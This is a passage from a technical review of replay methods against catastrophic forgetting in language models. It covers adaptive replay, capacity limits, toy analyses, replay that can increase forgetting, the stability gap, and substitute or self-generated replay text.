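| Old: forum post | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| Old: Python code | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no |
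| Old: textbook page | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | no |

Replay makes up 50% of the batch at this step. Ranking chunks by loss alone would have put the list of case numbers first, although even the specialist can barely predict it. At the first training step, the current model is the same as the starting model, so every old chunk scores zero and the batch is almost entirely new text. As the model learns the legal text, new chunks score lower and old chunks score higher, so replay takes up more of the batch.

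#### Results against fixed shares

The main experiments use Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, and replay text from its own pretraining data. Each run adds one domain, either legal text or German. The total is about 12 billion training tokens including replay, so more replay means less new text. Forgetting is the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, averaged over 14 sources, with any fall counted as zero. The last column shows the average drop in score on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

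| New text | Replay | Loss on new text | Forgetting | Drop in test scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | none | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | fixed 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | fixed 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | fixed 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Legal | competition (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| German | none | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | fixed 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
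| German | fixed 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | fixed 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| German | competition (24% on average) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |

For legal text, the paper mainly compares its method with replaying a fixed 10% share. Loss on the new text was the same and forgetting was 43% lower (0.071 against 0.125), but the method replayed twice as much. Compared with a fixed 20% share, its advantage in forgetting shrinks to 0.071 against 0.082, with almost the same loss on legal text.

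The benefit is clearer for German. Competition used a 24% replay share and gave forgetting of 0.073, compared with about 0.10 for a fixed 24% share, estimated by interpolating between the fixed runs. It matched the forgetting of the fixed 32% share with a quarter less replay and learned German slightly better, but the two did equally well on the multiple-choice tests.

*Replay on Demand* reports only one run per setting and warns against reading much into small differences between settings. The evidence for the method is that the same pattern recurs with other models and domains.

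#### What the method replays, and when

Across the experiments, including those with two smaller Qwen models that replayed substitute text, the replay share started near zero and reached 19 to 32% towards the end. It jumped when the program began a second pass over the new text, whose chunks by then had lower scores, and when the learning rate began to fall.

The method also shifted replay towards the sources most vulnerable to forgetting. In the German run, it drew the most vulnerable sources, which were general web text, up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the replay text would predict, and it drew mathematics textbooks less often than theirs would. This narrowed the differences in forgetting between sources. When one source lost 0.10 more than another without replay, the gap between them was still about 0.09 on average with a fixed 17% share of replay, and 0.08 with a fixed 32%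 share. Competition reduced it to 0.04.

An ablation on the components suggests that choosing old chunks well isn't enough. All the variants in it had the same average replay share:

- When the program picked old chunks by their scores within a fixed share, the results were about the same as with random replay.
- Picking the new chunks by score as well improved learning of the new text.
- Letting old and new chunks compete improved learning further and cut forgetting substantially.

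This attributes most of the gain to changing the share of replay during training. But the ablation doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Forgetting is measured only at the end of the run, and the competing version does most of its replay late. A run with *random* replay would also do this if its share rose from zero to about 30% on a preset schedule. Parmar and colleagues found that timing alone can matter when they got better results by saving their question-and-answer text for the end of training. If a preset schedule did nearly as well, it would be a much better choice because it needs no scoring.

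The number of candidates matters little once it is large enough, and results were similar with two, four or eight per place in the batch. With 1.5 per place, half of them new, there are too few new chunks to fill the batch, so at least 25% of it must be replay.

#### What it costs

All the runs in the table trained on the same number of tokens but used different amounts of compute. Computing the loss on a chunk takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so scoring two candidates for every place adds about 67%. Training the specialist takes another full run, and computing the reference losses for the legal experiment adds about a quarter of a run. The total is about 2.9 times the compute of a run with a fixed share, unless a suitable specialist already exists.

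Because competition takes more compute, the fairest comparison is with a fixed replay share and more training. One legal run used 50% replay and twice as many training tokens. Its forgetting was 0.057, against 0.071 for competition, and its loss on legal text was slightly higher (0.976 against 0.967). The equivalent German run, with 65% replay, had forgetting of 0.051 against 0.073 and a German loss of 1.808 against 1.788. Plain replay thus gave better retention and slightly worse learning with less total compute, so competition isn't clearly better when compute is equal.

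A smaller model can help select the training batches. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, a specialist with 4 billion gave results as good as one with 9 billion. Another option is to record the batches that a small model selects and train a larger model on them in the same order. A Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters trained on German this way had forgetting of 0.076, compared with 0.130 for a fixed 32% replay share, though its test scores dropped slightly more (2.7 points compared with 2.3). In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which replayed substitute text, the two methods did about equally well, with forgetting of 0.024 for the recorded batches and 0.027 for the fixed share.

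The saving in computation is smaller than the parameter counts suggest. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the 12-billion-parameter model used to select its batches required more arithmetic per token than it did. It is still unknown whether a recorded sequence would work when the larger model really does take much more computation to train.

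#### Limits on where it works

The method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the replay text. If the store contains no chemistry, the model can forget chemistry without any score rising. The experiments therefore used a wide sample of pretraining text, 20% of the documents available. A developer who has kept only a small reservoir could still store each chunk's loss at the time, but the program would have few chunks to choose from and would repeat the same ones.

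Each run also added only one domain. In a longer sequence, the starting model is a poor reference for measuring forgetting of the middle domains. If a model trains on legal text and then German, the program has to measure forgetting of the legal text from the end of the legal stage, so it would need a saved model or saved losses for every stage.

Finally, the method does not fix the share of replay in advance, but it does fix the relative weight of old and new text. A rise of 0.1 in the loss on an old chunk counts as much as 0.1 of remaining learning on a new one. *Replay on Demand* calculates what the weights would be if every token the model had ever trained on counted equally. Nemotron's pretraining covered about 20 trillion tokens and the new corpus about 5 billion, so old text would get roughly 4,000 times the weight, and the model would hardly learn anything new. Weighting old and new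 chunks equally is a practical compromise. A developer who cares more about old abilities could multiply the scores of old chunks by a constant, but would then have to tune that constant, just as with a fixed share.

### Loss at storage time, and widening gaps

*SuRe* uses a much simpler signal. It stores the examples that the model predicts worst, computing each example's loss only once and giving every task equal room in the store. On a benchmark of 15 language tasks, its final accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling. Updating the store by recomputing the loss whenever a stored sequence came up for replay didn't help (71.4%). This is mild evidence that constant updating is unnecessary, at least in short fine-tuning runs.

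The advantage of *SuRe*'s selection over random replay disappeared in continual pretraining. On five subjects from biology to philosophy, average perplexity was 15.72 with *SuRe*'s selection and 15.66 with random replay. It dropped to 11.63 when the model trained with *SuRe*'s selection also kept a slow-moving average of its trained weights, but no run combined averaging with random replay, so averaging may account for the whole improvement over random replay. Storing high-loss text has the same weakness as grading by perplexity, because much of what is hard to predict in ordinary web text isn't worth remembering.

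MSSR, a method by Lu and colleagues, models forgetting over time by giving each stored example a "memory strength" that decays at every step, faster if the example's loss is high. Replaying an example resets its strength to 1 and slows its later decay. Examples with low strength are more likely to be replayed. FOREVER, a 2026 method by Feng, Wang and colleagues, also bases its replay on a forgetting curve.

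Lu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then on two stages of mathematics. Averaged over the two mathematics tests and MMLU, their full method, MSSR, scored 1.4 to 1.7 points above replay at fixed intervals. For Qwen2.5, the averages were 52.1% without replay, 52.8% with fixed replay and 54.5% with MSSR. In all three models the largest gain, 1.8 to 2.4 points, was on competition mathematics, which the models learned last and so had no time to forget. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better learning rather than better memory.

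MSSR also reduces replay during training, replaying often at first, then at longer and longer intervals with a smaller share of old examples each time, on the theory that repeated review makes the model's memory more stable. *Replay on Demand* does the opposite, starting with a share near zero and increasing it, because there is nothing to correct until the model begins to forget. Both can beat a fixed share in their own experiments, but nobody has compared the two schedules on the same model and text.

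## When does protecting old text cost the learning of new text?

Protecting old text hinders the learning of new text mainly when the model has no spare capacity or when replay takes the place of new text in a fixed training budget. Otherwise, a moderate share of replay interferes little and can even shorten training by making a high learning rate safer. In theory, replaying a few examples can also make forgetting worse, but there is little sign of this in language models that replay a broad sample of old text.

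### Two views of the trade-off

The older view is that the conflict is unavoidable because the same weights hold old and new knowledge, so anything that keeps old predictions steady must slow the learning of new ones. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) supports this view. When the store was large enough to represent all earlier tasks, forgetting dropped drastically, but the new task contributed less to training and the network mostly reused existing units. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that models later forgot more of the concepts they had learned more strongly. This correlation is weaker evidence, since a concept that gained more also has more to lose.

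Marek and colleagues argue that learning new text conflicts with retaining old text only when the training loss leaves out the old text, so that nothing preserves the old predictions, or when the model is too small to predict both well. If neither is true, the model should be able to learn the new text without forgetting the old.

The one-parameter model used earlier, with its lowest loss at θ = 0 on domain A and at θ = 4 on domain B, shows the second condition. Now add a second parameter φ, which affects only domain B:

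$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + \varphi - 4)^2$$

The model has enough capacity for both A and B, since both losses are zero at θ = 0 and φ = 4. But if it starts at θ = φ = 0 and trains on B alone, both parameters move equally and stop at 2, which leaves a loss of 2 on A. This forgetting was avoidable and happened because the training loss did not penalize the change in θ. With any replay share above zero, training ends at θ = 0 and φ = 4.

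### The frontier of old loss against new loss

In the one-parameter model, a replay share α leads to θ = 4(1 − α), which gives these results:

| Replay share | Loss on A (old) | Loss on B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Plotted with one loss on each axis, these points lie on a Pareto frontier, a curve from which the model cannot lower its loss on one domain without raising its loss on the other. Changing the replay share moves the model along this curve. Adding φ changes the frontier, in this case to a single point where both losses are zero.

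Finding the frontier for a real model takes many training runs. Feng and colleagues vary the learning rate and other settings, plot the two losses of every resulting model, and keep only the models that no other model from the same method beats on both. Comparing methods this way avoids the common mistake of treating a method as better because it forgets less, when it also learns less and may be equivalent to the other method with more replay. Li and colleagues found a real improvement in their monthly updates, where 50% replay with a falling learning rate beat equal shares for every month on both old and new months.

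The German runs of Ibrahim and colleagues show a trade-off between protecting old text and learning new text. The first 10% of replay raised the loss on German by only 0.02. Going from 25% to 50% raised it by 0.06, partly because replay displaced German text, and gave the old text little further protection. When Abbes and colleagues instead added replay on top of the new text, models of the same size generally learned the new languages better with more replay.

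### What happens when the model is nearly full

Marek and colleagues tested capacity with very small models, because training them until they can hold no more takes little compute. They first trained a transformer with 6 million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. No mixture gave it a low loss on both languages.

They then compared two models of this size. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million in all), a ratio that uses pretraining compute efficiently, and the other on 17,000 per parameter (about 100 billion). Both went on to train on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text, which the models had generated themselves. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities have moved from those it gave before the Spanish training and is zero if they haven't changed.

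The model with 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With 17,000 tokens per parameter, improving at one language meant getting worse at the other, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between them.

Further runs tested a wider range of penalties and trained each model until it reached a target loss on the new language, for at most 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the models that were small or had trained for very long never reached the target.

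Long pretraining also lowers a model's loss, so a model that has seen more text might forget more simply because it has more to forget. To rule this out, Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. In a similar experiment with web text and then mathematics, larger models again forgot less, with and without replay, but adding replay reduced forgetting much more than making the model larger did.

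These comparisons measure forgetting, not final quality. A model trained on 100 billion tokens starts with much better English than one trained on 120 million, so it could forget more and still end up better in both languages.

#### Why a full model has to give something up

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes of what it learns from 100 billion tokens. Once useful information about English fills that space, learning anything specific to Spanish displaces some of it.

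Replay can't remove a trade-off caused by limited capacity, because it adds no parameters. It only adds a term to the loss, which changes which parameter settings training reaches. If every setting that is better at Spanish is worse at English, even replay with unlimited old text and no sampling noise would have to trade one language against the other. A penalty strong enough to hold all the old predictions fixed would stop the model from learning any Spanish beyond what the two languages share.

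Still, even a full model can learn the first part of the new material with little forgetting. In the one-parameter model, the first step from θ = 0 to 0.4 raises the loss on A by only 0.08 and lowers the loss on B by 1.52. A full language model can presumably give up its least useful details first.

Larger models in practical use fall between the two extremes. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 2,700 per parameter. The 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model in the adaptive replay experiments was trained on roughly 1,700 per parameter, and Marek and colleagues note that some models built to be cheap to run have reached 60,000. It isn't clear how close any of these models is to full. Tokens per parameter is only a proxy, since a varied corpus takes longer to exhaust than a repetitive one, and most of the models that Marek and colleagues trained had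 46 million parameters or fewer. Using 50% replay raised the Nemotron model's loss on legal text by 0.02, which suggests that it still had room to learn.

### Replay and the learning rate

Even a model with spare capacity forgets more if it trains on new text with a high learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English to a loss of 3.2, then trained them on Spanish until they reached the same loss on Spanish. A low learning rate in the second stage reduced forgetting, and so did a high one in the first stage. Earlier work had linked high learning rates in pretraining to flatter minima, regions where a small change in the weights raises the loss only slightly.

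A low learning rate makes training take longer. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps needed and gave no further protection against forgetting.

Replay largely removed this tradeoff between speed and retention. Mixing old and new sequences in each batch let the models use a high learning rate, reach the target in much less time and still forget little. Marek and colleagues compare elapsed time instead of steps, so the comparison includes the time spent on replayed tokens.

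### When replay itself does harm

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on some of the old data can make a model worse at the old data. The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input features. The setting is favorable in that the data contain no noise, a single set of weights answers every task correctly, and the model trains on each task until its error is zero. But each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so one task alone doesn't determine all the weights.

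Replay does harm by moving error from one old example to another. Take a model with three weights, two old examples and one new one:

- old example P has features (1, 0, 0)
- old example Q has features (0.3, 0.3, 1)
- new example R has features (0, 0, 1)

Suppose after training on P and Q, the model's three weights are off from the correct ones by (0, 1, −0.3). Its answer to P is right because P uses only the first weight. Its answer to Q is also right because the errors cancel: 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.

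Training on R corrects the third weight and leaves the others unchanged, so the errors become (0, 1, 0). The answer to P is still right, but the answer to Q is now off by 0.3. If the model replays Q while it learns R, it has to fix Q without changing the third weight. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that works, which is to lower the first two weights by 0.5 each, and the errors become (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Q is right again, but P is now off by 0.5.

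| Replayed with R | Error on P | Error on Q | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| P | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying one old example chosen at random gives an average error of 0.17, almost twice the error without replay, while replaying both removes the error. So a little replay can increase forgetting, and only more replay reduces it. In their proof, Mahdaviyeh and colleagues make the damage larger by putting the equivalent of P in nearly every earlier task and the equivalent of Q in only one. As the number of tasks grows, average forgetting then shrinks towards zero without replay but stays constant if the model replays Q.

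They also proved an average-case version, in which both the training data and the replayed examples are random. For some pairs of very similar tasks, random replay raises the expected forgetting even when the number of replayed examples is a fixed fraction of the number of weights. In the version with three weights, replaying one example multiplies forgetting by at least 1.4. However, forgetting without replay is only about 0.016, on a scale where the model's remaining error after the first task is 1. When the tasks are different enough, replay can't increase forgetting on average, and when there is no forgetting without replay, it changes nothing.

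In small neural networks, replaying too few examples can increase forgetting. A network that learned to tell the digits 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7 forgot slightly more with two replayed images than with none, and replay started to help at four. When the network learned to tell 0 from 1 first and then 6 from 7, replay always helped.

#### Does this happen in language models?

The theory describes models that replay too few examples to determine the old task, but language models normally replay far more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the smallest replay share, 1% of the German run, was 2 billion tokens, and forgetting fell with each increase in the share from 0 to 50%. Language models also aren't trained to zero error, so training doesn't force them to fit a few replayed chunks exactly at the expense of everything else. Replaying a few hundred stored chunks until the model memorizes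 them would be closer to the case the theory describes.

Replaying a narrow selection of old text can still shift error onto other old text. The Wikipedia-only replay in *In-Cell Learning* is weak evidence of this, but it was compared with broader replay, so the result doesn't show that replaying only Wikipedia was worse than no replay. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal text alone with training on legal and general text, at the same overall budget. Adding the general text reduced forgetting of some abilities and increased it for others, depending on the model and the training method. The mechanism could be different from the one in linear regression, since the general text was also new training material with its own style.

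### How much replay does theory require?

No theory gives a replay share that a developer could use directly. In the linear setting of Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, forgetting disappears once the store holds as many independent examples as the model has weights, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) cites a stricter result, that preventing forgetting optimally requires, in general, perfect memory of the past. Both results are worst-case guarantees, and language models need much less stored text.

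A model can forget an early task even if it trains on all the data so far at every stage. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) shows this for a small network whose training examples each combine a useful signal with random noise that the network can memorize. If the signal for an early task is weak and the noise from later tasks builds up, the network can learn the task and later fall back to guessing. Putting tasks with strong signals first makes this less likely. But the proof assumes very few examples compared with the number of features, which makes noise easy to memorize. Training a model on a single pass through billions of tokens is a very different setting.

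*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for linear models trained in two ways: on a mix of old and new data, or on the new task first, followed by a review of each old task in turn. Reviewing afterwards works better when the tasks are very different. Forgetting also goes to zero as the number of parameters grows. This does not clearly support the capacity argument, because with a fixed number of examples, a linear model of this kind also learns less and less of the true solution as it grows, so it has less to forget.

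The most useful result for interpreting small stores may come from image classifiers. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish deep forgetting, in which the network's internal features no longer separate the old classes, from shallow forgetting, in which the features still separate them but the output layer no longer uses them correctly. After shallow forgetting, retraining only the output layer recovers the old accuracy. They prove that, under idealized conditions, any replay share above zero eventually keeps the old classes separable in the features. In their experiments, small stores prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more replay, and the gap between the two closed only when the store held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting to begin with. If language models work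 the same way, much of what they seem to forget would be quick to relearn, as Hetherington and Seidenberg found in small networks in the 1980s.

The number of stored examples needed to limit forgetting varies widely between task changes. *Neural Succession* (2026) tested 20 task changes with 0 to 1,000 stored examples. Keeping forgetting within 10% required a median of 100 examples and at most 325. The first 25 examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst, but no single rule predicted how many a given change would need.

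### Mixing the text in before it is needed

Replay usually protects what the model learned in its original pretraining. A developer who controls pretraining can also make knowledge taught later easier to protect by including some of the relevant text from the start. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a model forgets a subject less if text on it makes up a few percent of pretraining than if such text is introduced only afterwards.

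Feng and colleagues describe what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on 30 to 300 million tokens about music, and finally fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens about chemistry. In some runs they also mixed between a quarter and all of the music text into pretraining, where it made up at most about 3% of the tokens.

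Just after the music stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well, because each had trained on it until its predictions stopped improving. A difference appeared only after the chemistry stage, when the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

Those models had also seen more music text in total. To check whether this was the reason, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass over the music text and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. The more of it a model saw during pretraining, the worse it did on music right after the music stage, but the better it did on music after the chemistry stage.

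Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns first and can't later learn a pattern that pretraining left at exactly zero. If music is absent from pretraining, the network can fit it later only by changing features it shares with other subjects, and training on chemistry changes those features again. If music is present early, the network develops features for music alone, and training on chemistry doesn't change them. Developing these separate features is like storing B in φ instead of θ in the toy model above. Real networks can develop new features during fine-tuning, so the theory exaggerates the difference.

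Early mixing shifted the whole frontier in all four domain sequences tested. Adding 1% replay of web text during the music stage shifted it further. In a model with 1 billion parameters, replay did less for the music but still helped preserve general web text. Early mixing requires the developer to know years ahead, or at least one training run ahead, what the model will need. Most people who fine-tune a model can't use it because they didn't pretrain the model.

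### The stability gap

Performance on old material often drops sharply just after training moves to a new domain, then partly or fully recovers. This temporary drop is called the stability gap, and testing only at the end of each stage misses it.

The stability gap also appears in language models. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained OpenLlama, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 50 billion tokens of medical text taken from general web pages and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its scores on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above their starting level. Its perplexity on medical Wikipedia pages fell steadily over the same period, so the model was learning medicine from the start while temporarily losing some of its ability to answer questions. Its scores on common-sense questions also fell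 and then began to recover. TinyLlama had the same dip on medical questions, as did a 410-million-parameter model on common-sense tasks when trained on more general web text.

Guo and colleagues attribute the dip to a conflict between two gradients, one for learning the new text and one for keeping old abilities. The second starts close to zero and grows as performance falls, as the gradient from replayed text does. But their main run used no replay, so any gradient that preserved old abilities must have come from the medical text itself, which was ordinary web prose and probably resembled much of the pretraining data. A high learning rate early in the stage could also cause some of the dip.

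More replay can shrink the gap but may not remove it. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap even with full replay, when the network trains on all the old and new data together. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that other researchers have seen it even when the old and new data come from the same distribution. The two-parameter toy model shows how the gap can arise without any lasting conflict between the domains. Suppose the model has finished learning A and now trains on B with 50% replay. At first the gradient from A is zero, so B pulls both θ and φ upwards. With small steps, θ reaches about 1.1 before the replayed text pulls it back to 0. The loss on A rises from 0 to about 0.6 and then returns to 0, and the model ends up perfect on both domains.

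Guo and colleagues improved scores during the first pass through the data by keeping the training mixture closer to the original pretraining data. They replaced only the general web text in OpenLlama's pretraining mixture with medical text, so about 18% of the tokens still came from the other original sources. Combining this mixture with several passes over a smaller, better selection of medical text raised the average medical score from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training tokens.

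The dip can also last beyond the end of training. Elhady and colleagues saw models lose in-context learning when adapted to a new language. They describe this as an extreme case of the stability gap and note that models sometimes never recover. A short stage is risky because it may end before the recovery. If Guo and colleagues had stopped after 5 billion medical tokens, their model would have had more medical knowledge than before but answered medical questions worse.

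## Can other text stand in for the stored original?

Other text can usually stand in for the stored original. Public text, or text that the old model generates, can prevent about as much forgetting as the original if training penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that text. Public text usually also helps under the ordinary next-token loss, but in one experiment it made forgetting worse. Stored originals are probably still better for preserving exact wording and particular facts, though few experiments test this directly.

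### Why the original may be missing

Most companies that release a model's weights keep its pretraining data private, as Marek and colleagues point out. Anyone who continues training Llama 3 or Qwen3.5 therefore has to replay other text. Even the company that trained a model may have to delete some of its training text, for example because a license expired or someone asked for their data to be erased.

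Developers can then replay:

- public text of a similar kind
- text that the model generates itself
- a mixture of generated text and whatever part of the original they can still get

According to *Reading the News* (2026), a paper on adapting models to Swedish journalism, developers who don't know a model's pretraining mixture typically sample code and English from open collections instead, and higher-quality sources bring larger gains in the new domain. One such source is the educational web text that Fu and colleagues mixed with phone transcripts.

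### Two losses for replayed text

A developer can train on replayed text in two ways. The ordinary way is to predict each replayed token. The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the old model and penalize any difference between its next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. Write π for the old model, θ for the one in training, and v for any token in the vocabulary. At position n, given the tokens before it, the two losses are

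$$L_{\text{next}} = -\log p_\theta(x_n) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{match}} = \sum_v p_\pi(v)\,\log\frac{p_\pi(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The matching loss is the KL divergence, which also served as the penalty in the English and Spanish experiments. If the old model generated the token x_n, the average next-token loss is

$$-\sum_v p_\pi(v)\log p_\theta(v) = L_{\text{match}} - \sum_v p_\pi(v)\log p_\pi(v)$$

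The last term doesn't depend on θ. On text sampled from the old model, the two losses therefore have the same gradient on average.

Next-token loss gives noisier gradients than matching the old model's probabilities. Suppose the old model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and training on the new domain hasn't started, so the new model gives the same probabilities. The gradient with respect to each token's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target. With matching, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, so the gradient is exactly zero. With next-token loss, the target is 1 for the token that came up and 0 for the other, so the gradient is (−0.3, 0.3) if it was "cat" and (0.7, −0.7) if it was "dog". These average to zero over many samples, but a single batch can still push the model away from the old one.

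This agreement requires sampling with the old model's own probabilities. If the developer sampled more cautiously, so that "cat" came up 85% of the time, next-token replay would train the model towards a probability of 0.85.

When the replayed text comes from another source, next-token replay and matching train the model towards different probabilities, even on average. If "cat" follows a given context 40% of the time in a public collection, next-token replay pulls the model's probability for "cat" towards 0.4, while matching keeps it at the earlier model's 0.7.

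Matching the old model's probabilities takes more storage or computation than training on the replayed tokens alone. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing those probabilities at two bytes each would take 256 kilobytes per replayed token, compared with four bytes for the token itself. Running the frozen model during training avoids this storage but adds about a third to the computation for training on the replayed text.

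### Text the model generates itself

Marek and colleagues first tried generated replay on their four toy tasks, including addition and digit sorting. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the old tasks from it. Training on these samples eliminated the forgetting.

They then fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter web-text model on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the mathematics but forgot much of the web text, and LoRA learned less and forgot even more. Matching the old model's distribution led to the least forgetting, whether on real web text or generated text, and next-token replay led to only slightly more.

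These runs used a replay weight of 10. Only one sequence in five was replayed, but for next-token loss that weight gives old text as much influence as a 91% replay share would. The learning rate was also very low. So the experiment shows that generated text can replace real text when replay is weighted heavily, but not how little generated text would be enough.

Each generated sequence began with a marker for the corpus it was meant to imitate. Without the marker, the model would have had no cue for which corpus to imitate, and its measured loss on old text would have risen even if it had forgotten nothing.

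Assistant models are harder to sample from. Their final training usually computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so they may not be able to write realistic user prompts, and it isn't clear which prompts would cover everything from pretraining. Earlier methods gave the model help with generating text. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), *Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* prompts the model with examples to generate text, then refines the output. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reconstructs a general instruction dataset from the model and mixes it with the new data.

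Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Matching removed almost all the forgetting, and it worked equally well with Llama's own generated text and with the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. But next-token replay of the OLMo text led to more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this replay forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution on top of Verilog. Their explanation fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't test it. This was also their only experiment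 with a model of a billion parameters.

### Next-token replay of public text

Other experiments found that next-token replay of public text helps. In *GeRe*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 classification and question-answering tasks in a row. They picked the fixed collection of 1,000 replay texts arbitrarily from SlimPajama. After the last task, they measured general knowledge with MMLU and averaged accuracy over all 15 tasks:

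| Replay of 1,000 public texts | MMLU (%) | Average of the 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| Next-token loss | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| Next-token loss plus matching the old distribution | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Next-token loss plus matching the last layer's values | 60.7 | 72.6 |
| Next-token loss plus keeping those values in their old range | 60.8 | 74.5 |

The model scored 66.5% on MMLU before fine-tuning. Training it on all 15 tasks together gave an average score of 81.0% across those tasks. The figures are averages of three runs.

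The last row is the paper's own method. For each number in the model's final layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation over the 1,000 texts before fine-tuning. Values more than one standard deviation above the mean count as high, those more than one standard deviation below it count as low, and the rest count as neutral. The loss penalizes a value only when it leaves its original range. This allows more movement than matching the exact values, but at the same loss weight (100), the two methods were level on MMLU and only 1.5 points apart on the tasks.

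Much of the benefit on the 15 tasks may come from preventing a problem specific to this training setup. With LoRA and no replay, the model already averaged 73.4% on the tasks, and no replay method raised this by more than about two points. Replay still protected general knowledge with LoRA: MMLU was 55.8% without replay, 58.7% with next-token loss, and 65.3% with the range method.

The fixed collection also favors methods that match the old model. In the full fine-tuning runs, the model went through the same 1,000 texts 15 times per task, or 225 times in all. Next-token loss pushes the model to memorize those texts, whereas a matching loss only pushes it to agree with the old model.

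Zhang and colleagues found little difference between next-token loss and distribution matching, which seems to contradict Marek and colleagues. But Marek and colleagues replaced next-token loss with matching, while Zhang and colleagues added matching to it. The next-token loss on the replayed texts therefore still pulled Zhang and colleagues' model towards the public text.

Next-token replay of public text helped in *GeRe* but hurt in the Verilog experiment, and the reason is less clear. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of a collection built to reproduce the original LLaMA's training data, so it may resemble Llama 3.1's pretraining text more closely than the OLMo text did. The *GeRe* model also lost 28 points on MMLU without replay, so there was a lot for replay to recover. Testing both collections on one model, with both training losses, would settle the question.

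### Borrowed pretraining data for Qwen

*Replay on Demand* also used next-token replay of borrowed text. Its Qwen3.5 experiments replayed Nemotron's pretraining data. The results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model include the paper's adaptive method, which favors the old chunks whose loss has risen most:

| New text | Replay | Rise in loss on Nemotron text | Drop in test scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
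| German | none | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| German | fixed 17% | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| German | fixed 32% | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| German | adaptive (16% on average) | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Legal | none | 0.571 | 14.7 |
| Legal | fixed 10% | 0.075 | 7.0 |
| Legal | fixed 20% | 0.044 | 5.5 |
| Legal | adaptive | 0.031 | about 5.9 |

Replaying borrowed text cut the drop in test scores by about half and the rise in loss by around 90%, so the loss made retention look much better than the scores did. This mismatch affected the adaptive method most. On German, the adaptive method had a lower loss than a fixed 17% share but a larger drop in scores, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. Most of the gap was in reasoning and mathematics. These are single runs, so the 0.9-point difference could be chance.

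An approximation in *Replay on Demand* explains how the loss can mislead. Let Δ be the change in the model's weights since the start, g the gradient of the loss on the replay text at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Then

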